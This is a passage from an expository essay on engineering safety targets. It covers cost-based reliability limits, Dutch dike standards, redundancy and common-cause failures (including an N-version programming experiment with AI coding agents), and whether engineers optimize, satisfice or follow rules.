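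Their remedy, now part of the international standard ISO 2394, is a minimum based on the marginal lifesaving cost principle, which holds that a society should keep paying for extra safety as long as the next life saved costs no more than the society is willing to pay to save one. Specialists often derive that sum from the Life Quality Index, which combines income per head with life expectancy and working time. Köhler explains in *Target Reliability II* that this minimum is kept apart from the ordinary optimization because how much a society wants to spend on saving lives should not depend on how much somebody stands to gain from a particular building.

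In the worked example, suppose the $50 million covers only economic loss and society will pay $2 million to save a life. If a collapse would kill ten people, the lives at stake are worth $20 million on this scale, and the highest acceptable failure probability is 0.434 × 10,000 ÷ 20,000,000, or about 22 in 100,000. The owner's economic calculation already gives a stricter limit of 8.7 in 100,000, so the minimum changes nothing. If a collapse would kill fifty people, the highest acceptable probability drops to about 4.3 in 100,000, and the owner has to build a stronger structure than the economic calculation alone would require.

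In *Determining Target Reliability Index of Structures Based on Cost Optimization*, Liu, Yang and Frangopol (2021) calculate an economic index that puts no price on deaths and an acceptable index based on limits on the risk of death, then take the higher of the two. This keeps the target from depending on how someone prices a death, but it ignores one kind of loss whenever the other gives the higher index. Adding fifty lives at $2 million each to the $50 million gives a total loss of $150 million and a target failure probability of 2.9 in 100,000, which is stricter than either limit alone. It is not obvious why an engineer who accepts the $2 million figure should forgo the added safety.

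*Target reliabilities for key members in building structures* warns that criteria based on the Life Quality Index can also allow higher risks to life than current design practice does. For key members, whose failure could kill many people, it proposes inferring target reliabilities from the risks that existing Eurocode designs implicitly accept.

Another approach is to limit the risk to each person. Vrouwenvelder multiplies the yearly chance of failure by the chance that a failure kills a given person, and requires the result to stay below some multiple of 1 in 100,000. If a collapse would kill one occupant in ten and the multiple is 1, the yearly chance of failure must stay below 1 in 10,000. Engineers base the multiple on risks that people already accept, taking into account how voluntary the risk is and what safety costs. Vrouwenvelder puts the yearly chance of death at about 1 in 9,000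 for accidents at home and 1 in 13,000 for travel by car.

British law handles cost differently again. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer should weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 also uses "reasonably practicable", and safety engineers know the principle as ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable".

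The rule leans towards safety, since it requires a precaution even when it costs somewhat more than it is worth. The courts have never fixed how large the disproportion must be. If it were a factor of ten, the designer in the worked example would have to keep adding strength until the next slice cost ten times the loss it prevented. The designer would then stop at a failure probability of 8.7 in a million, with one more unit of strength than before. That extra unit costs $10,000 and prevents about $3,900 of expected loss.

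Even a factor of ten would not justify lifeboats on Hansson's supposedly unsinkable ship, because according to its risk analysis they would cost hundreds of times the values used here for each life saved. Hansson would fit them anyway in case the analysis is wrong, a possibility that none of these rules quantifies.

### The Dutch dikes

The Netherlands has applied this reasoning on a national scale for seventy years. On 1 February 1953 a storm broke the sea defences in the south-west in 67 places and killed over 1,800 people. The government appointed a committee to prevent another such disaster, and the committee asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam, among others, for advice. The mathematician David van Dantzig published the method in 1956.

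Until a few decades earlier, Dutch engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood on record at that place. By 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder had shown that the record was a poor guide. He plotted the high tides at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 and found that the yearly chance of a tide above a given height fell by a constant proportion with each equal increase in height, with no sign of a maximum. On the line that the Mathematical Centre later fitted to the data, a flood about 75 centimetres higher is ten times less likely. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), Van Dantzig concluded that every height has some chance of being exceeded, and conceded that the word "prevention" in the title was somewhat misleading.

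If no height was safe, the committee needed another reason to stop. Van Dantzig assumed that raising the dikes would cost a fixed sum plus *k* guilders for each metre, and that a flood would destroy everything behind them, with a total value *V*. Flood damage would recur over the years, so he added up the expected losses of all future years, discounted at an interest rate *r*. In the simplest version the total cost is lowest when the yearly chance of a flood is

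p = r k ÷ (α V)

where α says how quickly the chance of a flood falls with height. This is the same formula as for the strength of a building, with the price of a metre of dike in place of the price of strength and the discount rate in place of the number of years.

Van Dantzig then made the model more realistic by allowing for rising wealth and for dikes that sink relative to the sea by perhaps 0.7 metres a century. Most of the inputs were rough guesses, so he chose the most pessimistic reasonable value for each, which gave a dike height of 6.73 metres. He judged that about 6 metres was safe enough because the worst cases were unlikely to all happen together.

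Deaths were the hardest loss to account for. Any value for a life that seemed acceptable as a general norm would have barely raised the dikes, because the best height grows only with the logarithm of the loss. Van Dantzig thought it senseless to add a centimetre for human lives. He tried doubling the value of everything behind the dikes to cover lives, cultural goods and the general shock of a flood. With his figures, doubling adds about a quarter of a metre. He wrote that the responsible authorities had to choose the right multiplier, and that it could not come from mathematics or economics.

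The committee's analysis led to a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year for Central Holland, which includes Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) describes how standards were set elsewhere. For the other coastal areas, the committee scaled the standard by the damage a flood would do and ignored the cost of the dikes. Along the rivers, a later committee chose 1 in 1,250, partly because earlier dike works had spoiled the landscape, and did not consider anything stricter. These standards became law in 1996. They referred to the yearly chance of water rising above the level a dike had to withstand. The actual chance of a flood was typically two to five times higher, largely because engineers had underestimated how often water seeps under a dike and erodes it from below.

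Carel Eijgenraam, an economist at the Dutch government's planning bureau, later called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong" in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*. Van Dantzig had returned the dikes to the same flood probability each time they were raised. But the dikes protect more wealth each year as the economy grows, so Eijgenraam argues in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* that the expected yearly loss should stay within a fixed range instead. This requires the flood probability to keep falling. Similarly, the leftover $4,300 in the worked example stays constant while the target becomes stricter.

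Kind used an improved version of the model to calculate the best standard for every protected area in 2050, counting a death at about €7 million. Three areas show how much the cost of dikes matters:

| Area | Flood damage | Cost of cutting flood risk tenfold | Best standard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Central Holland, near Rotterdam | €75 billion | €348 million | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe, between the rivers | €71 billion | €850 million | 1 in 2,700 |
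| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 8,700 |

A flood in the Betuwe would do nearly as much damage as one near Rotterdam, but the area needs very long dikes, so its calculated standard allows floods five times as often. Zutphen has less than a tenth as much to lose as the Betuwe, but its standard is stricter because protection there is cheap. Kind also found that the results were uncertain, with about a factor of five between the low and high estimates. The general pattern held despite this uncertainty, with river standards too lax and many coastal ones relatively strict. The results did not support the 2008 recommendation of the government's second Delta Committee to make every standard at least ten times stricter, which the committee had made without analysing costs and benefits.

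Since January 2017, Dutch law has set dike standards as a yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of dike, nearly all between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000. As a minimum, nobody living behind a dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. The government sets a stricter standard where the economic calculation or the risk of very many deaths in one flood justifies it. The dikes have until 2050 to meet the standards.

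## How redundancy works and where adding more stops helping

A designer can sometimes lower the probability of failure more easily by adding a second part that can do the whole job if the first one fails than by strengthening the first. In the 1950s engineers were building computers from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes, and they usually tried to improve a machine by improving each component. As Downer (2009) recounts in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of how regulators judge complex technology, the mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1956 that a machine could be more reliable than its parts. Several identical units would process the same data, and the machine would accept the result that most of them gave.

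### Multiplying small probabilities

Suppose a pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when a plant needs it, and one working pump is enough. The plant has two, and they fail independently, which means that the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. Both then fail together 1 time in 10,000. Three would fail together 1 time in a million. If each of *n* units fails with probability *p*, the general formula is

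P(all fail) = p<sup>n</sup>

Each extra pump costs about the same and divides the failure probability by the same factor, so the earlier cost calculation for a building's strength also applies to pumps.

The formula also lets engineers claim reliability they could never demonstrate by testing. Aviation authorities expect an airliner's most dangerous system failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, or some 114,000 years of continuous flying, which is too long to test. But engineers can show that a single unit has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, square that probability, and claim less than 1 in 100 million for a pair.

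Downer argues that regulators have come to depend on this step, which is only as good as the assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify that assumption for software at such extreme reliability.

### Failures that backups share

On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747, which could fly on one engine, lost all four over the Indian Ocean. According to Downer, the industry thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Volcanic ash had clogged every engine, and they restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the ash cloud.

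A common-cause failure is one in which a single event disables several backups together. The cause can be a maintenance error or a software fault. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff refitted the oil lines of all three engines without their sealing rings. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996 because its guidance computer and the identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other, on a number too large for either to handle.

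The simplest way to allow for such events is to split each unit's failures into those that are its own and those that hit every unit at once. If *c* is the shared fraction,

P(all fail) ≈ c p + ((1 − c) p)<sup>n</sup>

Engineers call this the beta-factor model because they usually write the shared fraction as β. They also use β for the reliability index, which is unrelated. If a tenth of the pump's failures are shared, 0.001 of its 0.01 chance of failing comes from shared causes and 0.009 from causes of its own.

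| Pumps | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001081 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010007 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

The second pump still makes a total failure about nine times less likely. The third reduces the remaining probability by only about 7%, and no number of pumps can bring it below 0.001. An engineer who assumed three pumps failed independently would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 1,000.

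The model is crude, because a flood that disables two pumps might not reach a third on a higher floor. The shared fraction is also hard to measure, since joint failures are rare. Watson and Edwards (1979), in *Common-Mode Failures in Redundancy Systems*, reported that engineers generally had difficulty assessing how much these failures reduce the reliability of safety systems.

### Rules that count failures

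Most redundancy rules do not mention a probability. They require a system to survive a stated number of failures, usually one.

Electricity grids follow the N−1 criterion, where N is the number of elements in service, such as lines, transformers and generators. The European Commission's 2017 guideline on operating transmission systems requires the elements that remain after a failure to be "capable of accommodating the new operational situation" without breaching the grid's security limits. Operators then have to readjust the grid before it can safely lose another element. In August 2003 an Ohio utility lost three high-voltage lines to overgrown trees in about forty minutes while its alarm software was down, and the blackout that followed affected some 50 million people. Planning for one loss is a convention, and it treats a line that fails every year the same as a transformer that fails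 once in fifty years.

The single-failure criterion in US nuclear regulations similarly requires safety systems such as emergency cooling to work despite any one failure, defined as an occurrence that causes the "loss of capability of a component to perform its intended safety functions". If one occurrence disables several components, the regulations count that as a single failure, so the criterion covers some common-cause failures. But it does not cover two unrelated failures or an unrecognized design error. The choice of one failure is also a convention, and the criterion sets no target probability.

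Data centres commonly use N+1 redundancy, where N is the number of units needed to carry the load. If a hall needs four cooling units, its designers install five. The extra unit covers a breakdown or a repair, but not both at once, and it offers no protection if all five units depend on the same faulty controller. N+1 also becomes less reliable as N grows. If each unit has a 1 in 100 chance of being out of action, independently of the others, a hall that needs four units and has five will be short of cooling about 1 time in 1,000. A hall that needs forty and has forty-one will be short about 1 time in 16.

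US aviation rules limit both how few failures can cause a catastrophe and how probable one can be. The rule on aircraft wiring, *System safety* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and not to "result from a single failure". *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an extremely improbable condition as one "not anticipated to occur" during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. In practice, engineers take this to mean less than about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has also proposed a definition of "single failure" that includes any set of occurrences that cannot be shown to be independent. Under that definition, anyone who claims that two backups will not fail together would have to prove it.

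The usual explanation of the one-in-a-billion figure starts from accident records. Large aircraft were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them. To keep new designs from doing worse, the authorities allowed one such accident per ten million hours for all systems combined. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of that allowance, or one per billion hours.

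The calculation leaves out pilots and maintenance, which regulators assess separately, and the possibility that designers may be wrong about how a part will fail. In 2005 a Boeing 777 pitched upwards after leaving Perth because a failed accelerometer gave a high voltage, whereas its designers had assumed it would give zero. Downer accepts that airliners generally prove as safe as regulators predict, but he attributes this mainly to the long service record of earlier, similar aircraft, and very little to the reliability calculations.

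### Programs that fail together

Identical programs contain identical bugs, so running a second copy does not protect against them. N-version programming is an attempt to avoid this by having separate teams write programs from the same specification and taking a majority vote of the results.

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Their paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describes how 27 students at the two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each student so that they would not remove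 the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that they had checked extensively.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

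About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the specification required a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places.

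Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the originators of N-version programming, objected that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, and thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had no evidence of having tested independence, and that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs had also found that versions did not fail independently. Their answer on independence seems good, though neither experiment used professional programmers.

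Voting still helped even though the programs' failures were not independent. The average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while the average group of three gave a wrong result on about 4 in 100,000. That was some forty times the rate of about 1 in a million calculated from the individual programs' failure rates by assuming independence.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting among three programs at a time cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

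That improvement is less impressive than it looks, because one very bad program accounted for over half of all the individual failures, and two better ones can outvote it. The share with no failures was 56% for single programs and 68% for groups of three. Many of the remaining failures came from a geometrical mistake that agents from different companies made in all three languages. They used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. If two programs in a group of three make this mistake, they outvote the correct one.

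### When a backup adds risk

In the beta-factor model, an extra unit may be nearly useless, but it never does harm. Downer gives an invented example in which an extra engine does harm. An aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Otherwise the engines fail independently.

| Engines | Chance of losing the aircraft |
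|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |

A second engine greatly reduces the danger of losing all power, but a third adds more risk of an explosion than it is worth. The example ignores cost, so two engines are best even for someone who cares only about the probability of success. Boeing made the same argument, with far smaller probabilities, for giving its 777 two engines.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, author of *Normal Accidents* (1984), was more concerned about complexity. Redundancy adds parts, which can interact in ways nobody expects. Downer reports Perrow's view that the Space Shuttle's extensive backups made its workings mysterious even to its designers. A backup also needs a mechanism to detect the failure and switch over, and that mechanism can fail too. Giving it a backup of its own would require another switch, so at some point engineers have to rely on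 a single mechanism working.

An added safety device can also cause an accident. During construction of the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor in Michigan, engineers fitted zirconium liners below the core as a safety upgrade, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. Two liners came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and on 5 October 1966 two fuel assemblies partly melted. Touran (2022) puts the blockage at 97%. Workers later removed the flow guides that the liners had covered, after deciding that the guides served no useful safety purpose.

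The political scientist Scott Sagan examined redundancy in which the backups are people. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he responded to calls for more guards at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001, warning that the extra guards could make the facilities less secure. Norman (2004) summarizes Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*.

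Sagan's first reason is common-mode failure, his term for a common-cause failure. With guards, the cause can be an insider, since each new recruit is another person who might be helping the attackers. His second reason is shirking, as people take less care when they know that others are checking the same thing. Norman suspects this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004. Switches had apparently been installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in the spacecraft's reviews.

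The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Downer sees something like it in the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. NASA knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster rockets' joints were a problem, but each had a second ring behind it, which helped make managers confident enough to launch.

### How large are these effects?

Bunn (2004) replied in the same journal with *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. He agrees that guards are not like independent components and adds reasons of his own, such as hurried recruitment and tired staff, but objects that nobody has measured how strong these effects are. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that one guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, which brings it to zero with six guards.

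Bunn replaced the subtraction with a proportional loss. The figures below follow from these assumptions if one successful guard is enough for the whole guard force to succeed.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of their effectiveness per added guard | Each loses 5% of their effectiveness per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
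| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a facility should stop at two guards. If each guard instead loses 5% of their effectiveness, a third and fourth still help, but later ones add almost nothing. Bunn finds a proportional loss more plausible because many facilities around the world use large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't think individual guards become useless after the first few.

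More guards can also make each one more effective. Guards who expect to lose may run away, and some at US nuclear plants said they probably would. A larger force also allows a two-person rule for every critical task, which is a defence against insiders. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty would matter much less.

Bunn also objects that a guard force is effective only against threats up to a certain size. Guards who could defeat three attackers might have no chance against ten. Another guard may therefore add almost nothing against a small attack but still be needed against a larger one. He recommends settling the question with data from exercises in which mock attackers, using equipment similar to laser tag, try to break into real facilities.

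Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system as it gained guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Common-mode failure could make the system backfire, but overcompensation alone could not. The simulation does not show how strong these effects are at a real plant.

Downer calls redundancy indispensable and does not recommend removing backups. He mostly objects to how much confidence people place in the calculations.

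### Another copy or a different one

An engineer who wants more safety than two pumps provide can add a third or reduce the failures the two share. If a tenth of failures are shared, a third pump lowers the chance of total failure from 0.001081 to 0.0010007. Halving the shared fraction without adding a pump lowers it to about 0.0006.

The better choice depends on what causes most of the remaining risk. Adding another pump makes sense when the existing two rarely fail from a shared cause. If only one failure in a thousand were shared, two pumps would fail together about 11 times in 100,000, and a third would cut that to about a tenth.

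Engineers have several ways to reduce the risk that one cause disables every unit. They can separate the units, as aircraft designers do when they space engines along the wing inside casings built to hold in broken blades. They can build the units to different designs or have them measure different things, as when an aircraft finds its altitude from air pressure, radar and satellite signals. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine, a rule that would have protected the three engines of the L-1011.

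Diversity of this kind has limits too. Engines of different designs will all be damaged by a 20-pound swan if they were designed only for birds of up to four pounds. Storms can shake or soak every kind of sensor at once. Downer notes that experiments have found diverse units safer than identical ones, but less safe than truly independent ones would be.

In the table for the customer records archive described earlier, two copies left an expected loss of ten cents, assuming that copies fail independently. If a tenth of the failures were shared, perhaps because both machines are in the same building, the expected loss would be about $10.08. A third copy in that building would cost a dollar and reduce the expected loss by only about eight cents. Moving one of the existing copies elsewhere could reduce it by nearly ten dollars if the building were the only thing the copies shared.

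## Whether engineers optimize, satisfice or follow rules

An engineer might install two pumps rather than three because they calculated that a third would cost more than the failures it would prevent, because two were enough to reach a required probability that water would flow, or because a standard called for two. The finished plant would look the same in each case, so the evidence has to come from how engineers arrive at their targets.

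### The case for optimizing

Some engineers do derive their targets from costs. The targets in ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, are based on Rackwitz's calculations of the failure probability that minimizes total cost, according to *Target reliability indices for existing quay walls* (Roubos, Allaix and colleagues, 2019). The paper extends the method to the corroding steel of old quay walls in the port of Rotterdam. Under this method, a repair is worthwhile when the expected loss from leaving the wall alone exceeds the cost of the repair plus the expected loss that would remain afterwards. For example, a repair that costs €200,000 and leaves €50,000 of expected loss is worthwhile once the expected loss from doing nothing exceeds €250,000.

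Roubos and colleagues also mention setting a target by calibrating it against earlier design methods, which keeps the existing level of reliability. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, calls this the typical approach. Code writers take a representative set of structures designed under the current code, calculate how likely each is to fail, and average the results, giving common types of structure more weight. They adjust the new partial factors until designs under the new code reach the same average. The calculation does not include the cost of a failure or the price of steel. Teichgräber says that methods that consider the consequences of failure are rarely applied.

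A defender of the optimizing view could reply that the old practice was already close to the best level because engineers had corrected it over generations. The British safety factor for reinforcing steel shows how such corrections happen. It was 2.0 in the early twentieth century. In 1939, with steel short, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for members in bending and 1.8 for members in direct tension. An optimizer would also have cut the factor when steel became scarce, but after the war engineers judged the lower factors reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. Without the shortage, they might never have learned that 2.0 was more than they needed.

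Code writers do not always accept the results of optimization either. In *Safety philosophy of Eurocodes*, Calgaro (2011), who then chaired the committee responsible for those standards, reports that simple economic optimization has often led to unacceptably low safety factors. He writes that the choice of a safety level is, within certain limits, a matter of "arbitrary options of a political nature". He suggests that the authorities should be satisfied with dimensions near the lowest that the various national codes would give.

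### Safety that nobody counted

Writers of design codes who calibrate to past practice also carry over caution that does not appear in any safety factor, which engineers call hidden safety. It usually comes from simplified models that overstate loads or understate strength, and it becomes visible when someone uses a more accurate model.

Teichgräber considered what would happen if designers replaced the Eurocode's wind loads, which come from maps and general formulas, with loads based on site measurements and wind-tunnel tests. The required strength fell on average to 62% of the Eurocode value, and the average probability of failure rose to 4.2 times what it had been. The better model had removed safety that the code's writers had not explicitly included. Multiplying the wind load by a further 1.2 restored the old average reliability, and the required strength was still only 70% of the Eurocode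 value, because the designs were now stronger where the wind was worse and weaker where it was milder.

His second case was 27 variants of a concrete motorway bridge. When he replaced the Eurocode's traffic load with a simulation based on measured German traffic, the bridges needed 29% less steel. The bridges designed to the Eurocode had calculated yearly failure probabilities of around 1 in 10<sup>14</sup> to 1 in 10<sup>17</sup>. Even the lighter bridges were far below the Eurocode's target for ordinary buildings, which is about one in a million. Probabilities that small are a poor guide to how often real bridges fail, because a flood undermining a foundation or a human mistake is a much more likely cause. Even so, an engineer who knew these figures and was minimizing cost would not have paid for the extra steel.

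Hidden safety can be useful later. In a separate calculation, Teichgräber supposed that traffic loads on existing bridges had grown by 30%. When he reassessed the bridges with the better traffic model, about 69% could stay in service, and these were on average safer than the original target required. Nobody had planned this reserve, so it isn't evidence that the code writers had weighed its cost.

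The Eurocodes also give up some efficiency for simplicity. They apply the same factor of 1.5 to wind, snow and floor loads, although snow is harder to predict than the others. Köhler and colleagues calculated what would happen if each had its own factor (1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for floors) and the factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The standard deviation of the reliability index roughly halved, from 0.46 to 0.24. They conclude that design codes as conceived do not allow the best use of limited money and materials. An optimizer could justify simple rules because they save designers' time and prevent errors, but the codes do not contain a calculation showing that these savings are worth the extra concrete.

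### The price of a year of life

Comparing precautions across fields is another way to test whether engineers optimize. If regulators and engineers everywhere weighed costs against the same value for a year of life, they would add precautions until saving one more year of life cost about the same in every field.

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. In a later study of 185 measures, Tengs and John Graham claimed that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would save another 60,200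 lives a year.

The Georgetown law professor Lisa Heinzerling disputed this in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). According to her, nine of the ten most expensive measures on the first list were toxin controls that no agency had ever put into force. Nobody had proposed the most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved. Only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the later study had been implemented, and money that nobody was spending on the others could not be moved to save lives elsewhere. Tengs replied that experts thought some measures might have been partly in place without any regulation. Heinzerling finds it implausible that firms would voluntarily adopt such expensive measures, and this seems right.

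Her criticism means that the extreme figures support the optimizing view. Agencies often rejected these measures because the costs appeared to exceed the benefits, which is what a cost-weighing agency would do. The list also overstates the spread because it repeats measures that several analysts had estimated and ignores benefits other than lives saved, which are often a large part of the reason for environmental rules.

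However, some expensive measures seem to have been adopted. Tengs's own summary for the NCPA, a think tank, cites controls on radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. They cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life a decade, or about $5.4 million for each year of life saved.

A later study, *Review of Australian health economic evaluation*, found a median cost of A$18,100 per year of life gained, in many cases adjusted for quality of health, across 245 health measures. Twenty-one worked better and cost less than the alternative, and eleven worked worse and cost more. The review covers only health care, so it cannot show whether the gap between medicine and toxin control has closed. The evidence suggests that people weigh costs within a field, or at least reject the most extreme ones, but that nobody balances one field against another.

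### Good enough

Herbert Simon, who studied how organizations make decisions, proposed satisficing in the 1950s as an alternative to the optimizer of economic theory. He argued that people rarely know all their options or what each would lead to, and couldn't do the calculation if they did. Instead they set an aspiration level, look at options roughly one at a time, and take the first that reaches it. A house seller, for example, decides on an acceptable price and sells to the first buyer who offers it. The seller raises the price if good offers come easily and lowers it if none come. Simon and James March later compared satisficing to searching a haystack for a needle sharp enough to sew with, rather than for the sharpest one.

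Looking for a better offer takes effort, so Simon's seller has a reason to stop at the first acceptable one. The satisficer in the archive example has no such reason, and its rule allows a third copy.

In much of structural design, engineers treat safety as a threshold and then economize on everything else. A beam that passes the Eurocodes' strength check by 1% is as acceptable as one that passes by 40%. But after finding a beam that passes, a good designer keeps looking for a cheaper or lighter one that also does. Teichgräber describes codes as constraints within which engineers optimize each structure.

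Simon's account allows for this mixture. In his 1978 Nobel lecture he said that people can satisfice in two ways, by finding the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world. Van Dantzig's dike calculation is a good example of the first, because it derived an exact height from guessed inputs. On Simon's view, engineers are also satisficing when they minimize cost in a model and accept the answer because the model is good enough.

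### Spending the permitted failures

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, offer a clear modern case of satisficing. In a 2016 book, they argue that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, with exceptions such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. A user's phone, home network and internet provider all fail far more often than a good service does, so the user cannot notice the last small improvement in reliability, which may cost many times as much as the one before it.

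The engineers therefore agree on a target below 100% and treat the rest as an error budget. A service with a 99.9% target may be down for 0.1% of a 30-day period, or 43.2 minutes. If a faulty update takes the service down for 25 minutes, about 18 minutes remain. While budget remains, developers can keep releasing new features, which are a common cause of outages. When the budget is gone, they hold back releases and work on reliability until the service is within its target again. At 99.99% the budget would be 4.3 minutes, and one bad update could use it up.

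A team that never uses its error budget is probably moving too slowly. Google's engineers went further with Chubby, an internal service that many of the company's systems depend on. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams began to build systems that could not work without it. If Chubby has been more reliable than its target in a given quarter, its engineers deliberately take it down for a while. This makes the other systems safer because their owners have to prepare for an outage, but an agent trying only to maximize Chubby's availability would never do it.

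The target often comes from weighing costs. The book gives the example of a service that earns $1 million and could go from 99.9% to 99.99% availability. The improvement would be worth 0.09% of the revenue, or $900, so the engineers should not make it if it costs more. The people who choose the target can therefore optimize while the people who work to it satisfice.

### One day in ten years

North American electricity planners generally aim to have enough power plants that shortages cut off customers no more than one day in ten years. Customers lose power far more often than that because most power cuts come from damage to local lines, which the standard doesn't cover.

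The origin of the one-day-in-ten-years standard for power shortages is obscure. Histories usually trace it to the engineer Giuseppe Calabrese, who in the late 1940s published methods for calculating the probability of a shortage. No one appears to have derived it by comparing the cost of power plants with the cost of outages. Planners also disagree about what it means. Some read it as one shortage of any length in ten years, and others as 24 hours of shortage in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year.

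The difference is large, as an invented example shows. Suppose keeping one more megawatt of capacity available costs $100,000 a year and a typical shortage lasts three hours. The extra megawatt supplies one megawatt-hour for every hour of shortage.

| Reading of the standard | Shortage per year | Cost of each megawatt-hour of outage avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One three-hour shortage in ten years | 0.3 hours | about $333,000 |
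| 24 hours of shortage in ten years | 2.4 hours | about $42,000 |

Estimates of what customers lose in an outage commonly range from a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour. At $20,000, the stricter reading costs almost seventeen times what the avoided outage is worth, and total cost would be lowest at about five hours of shortage a year. The economist Michael Telson argued as early as 1975 that such standards were stricter than the benefits justified, and many later studies have reached the same conclusion. This simple calculation omits a saving that the Brattle Group and Astrape Consulting pointed out in a 2013 study for the federal energy regulator. When supply is tight but nobody loses power, spare plants also save money because utilities buy less emergency power at very high prices.

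Britain, by contrast, derived its standard from costs. In 2013 the government estimated that a new plant cost about £47,000 a year per megawatt and that customers lost about £17,000 for each megawatt-hour they went without. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 2.8 hours, and the government set the standard at three hours of expected shortage a year. Planners in Britain and Pennsylvania both follow a rule, since they work to a number they have been given, but only the British number comes from a cost calculation.

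An old rule has advantages even if nobody can justify its number. Neighbouring utilities share power in emergencies, and a common standard stops any one of them from relying on the others' plants. Regulators can easily check whether a utility meets the standard, and planners are unlikely to lose their jobs for having met it.

### Precautions that protect the person who takes them

People also exceed standards, partly out of fear of blame. Calgaro opens his paper with the Code of Hammurabi, under which a builder whose badly built house collapsed and killed its owner was to be put to death. A builder facing that penalty would use more bricks than the owner would want to pay for.

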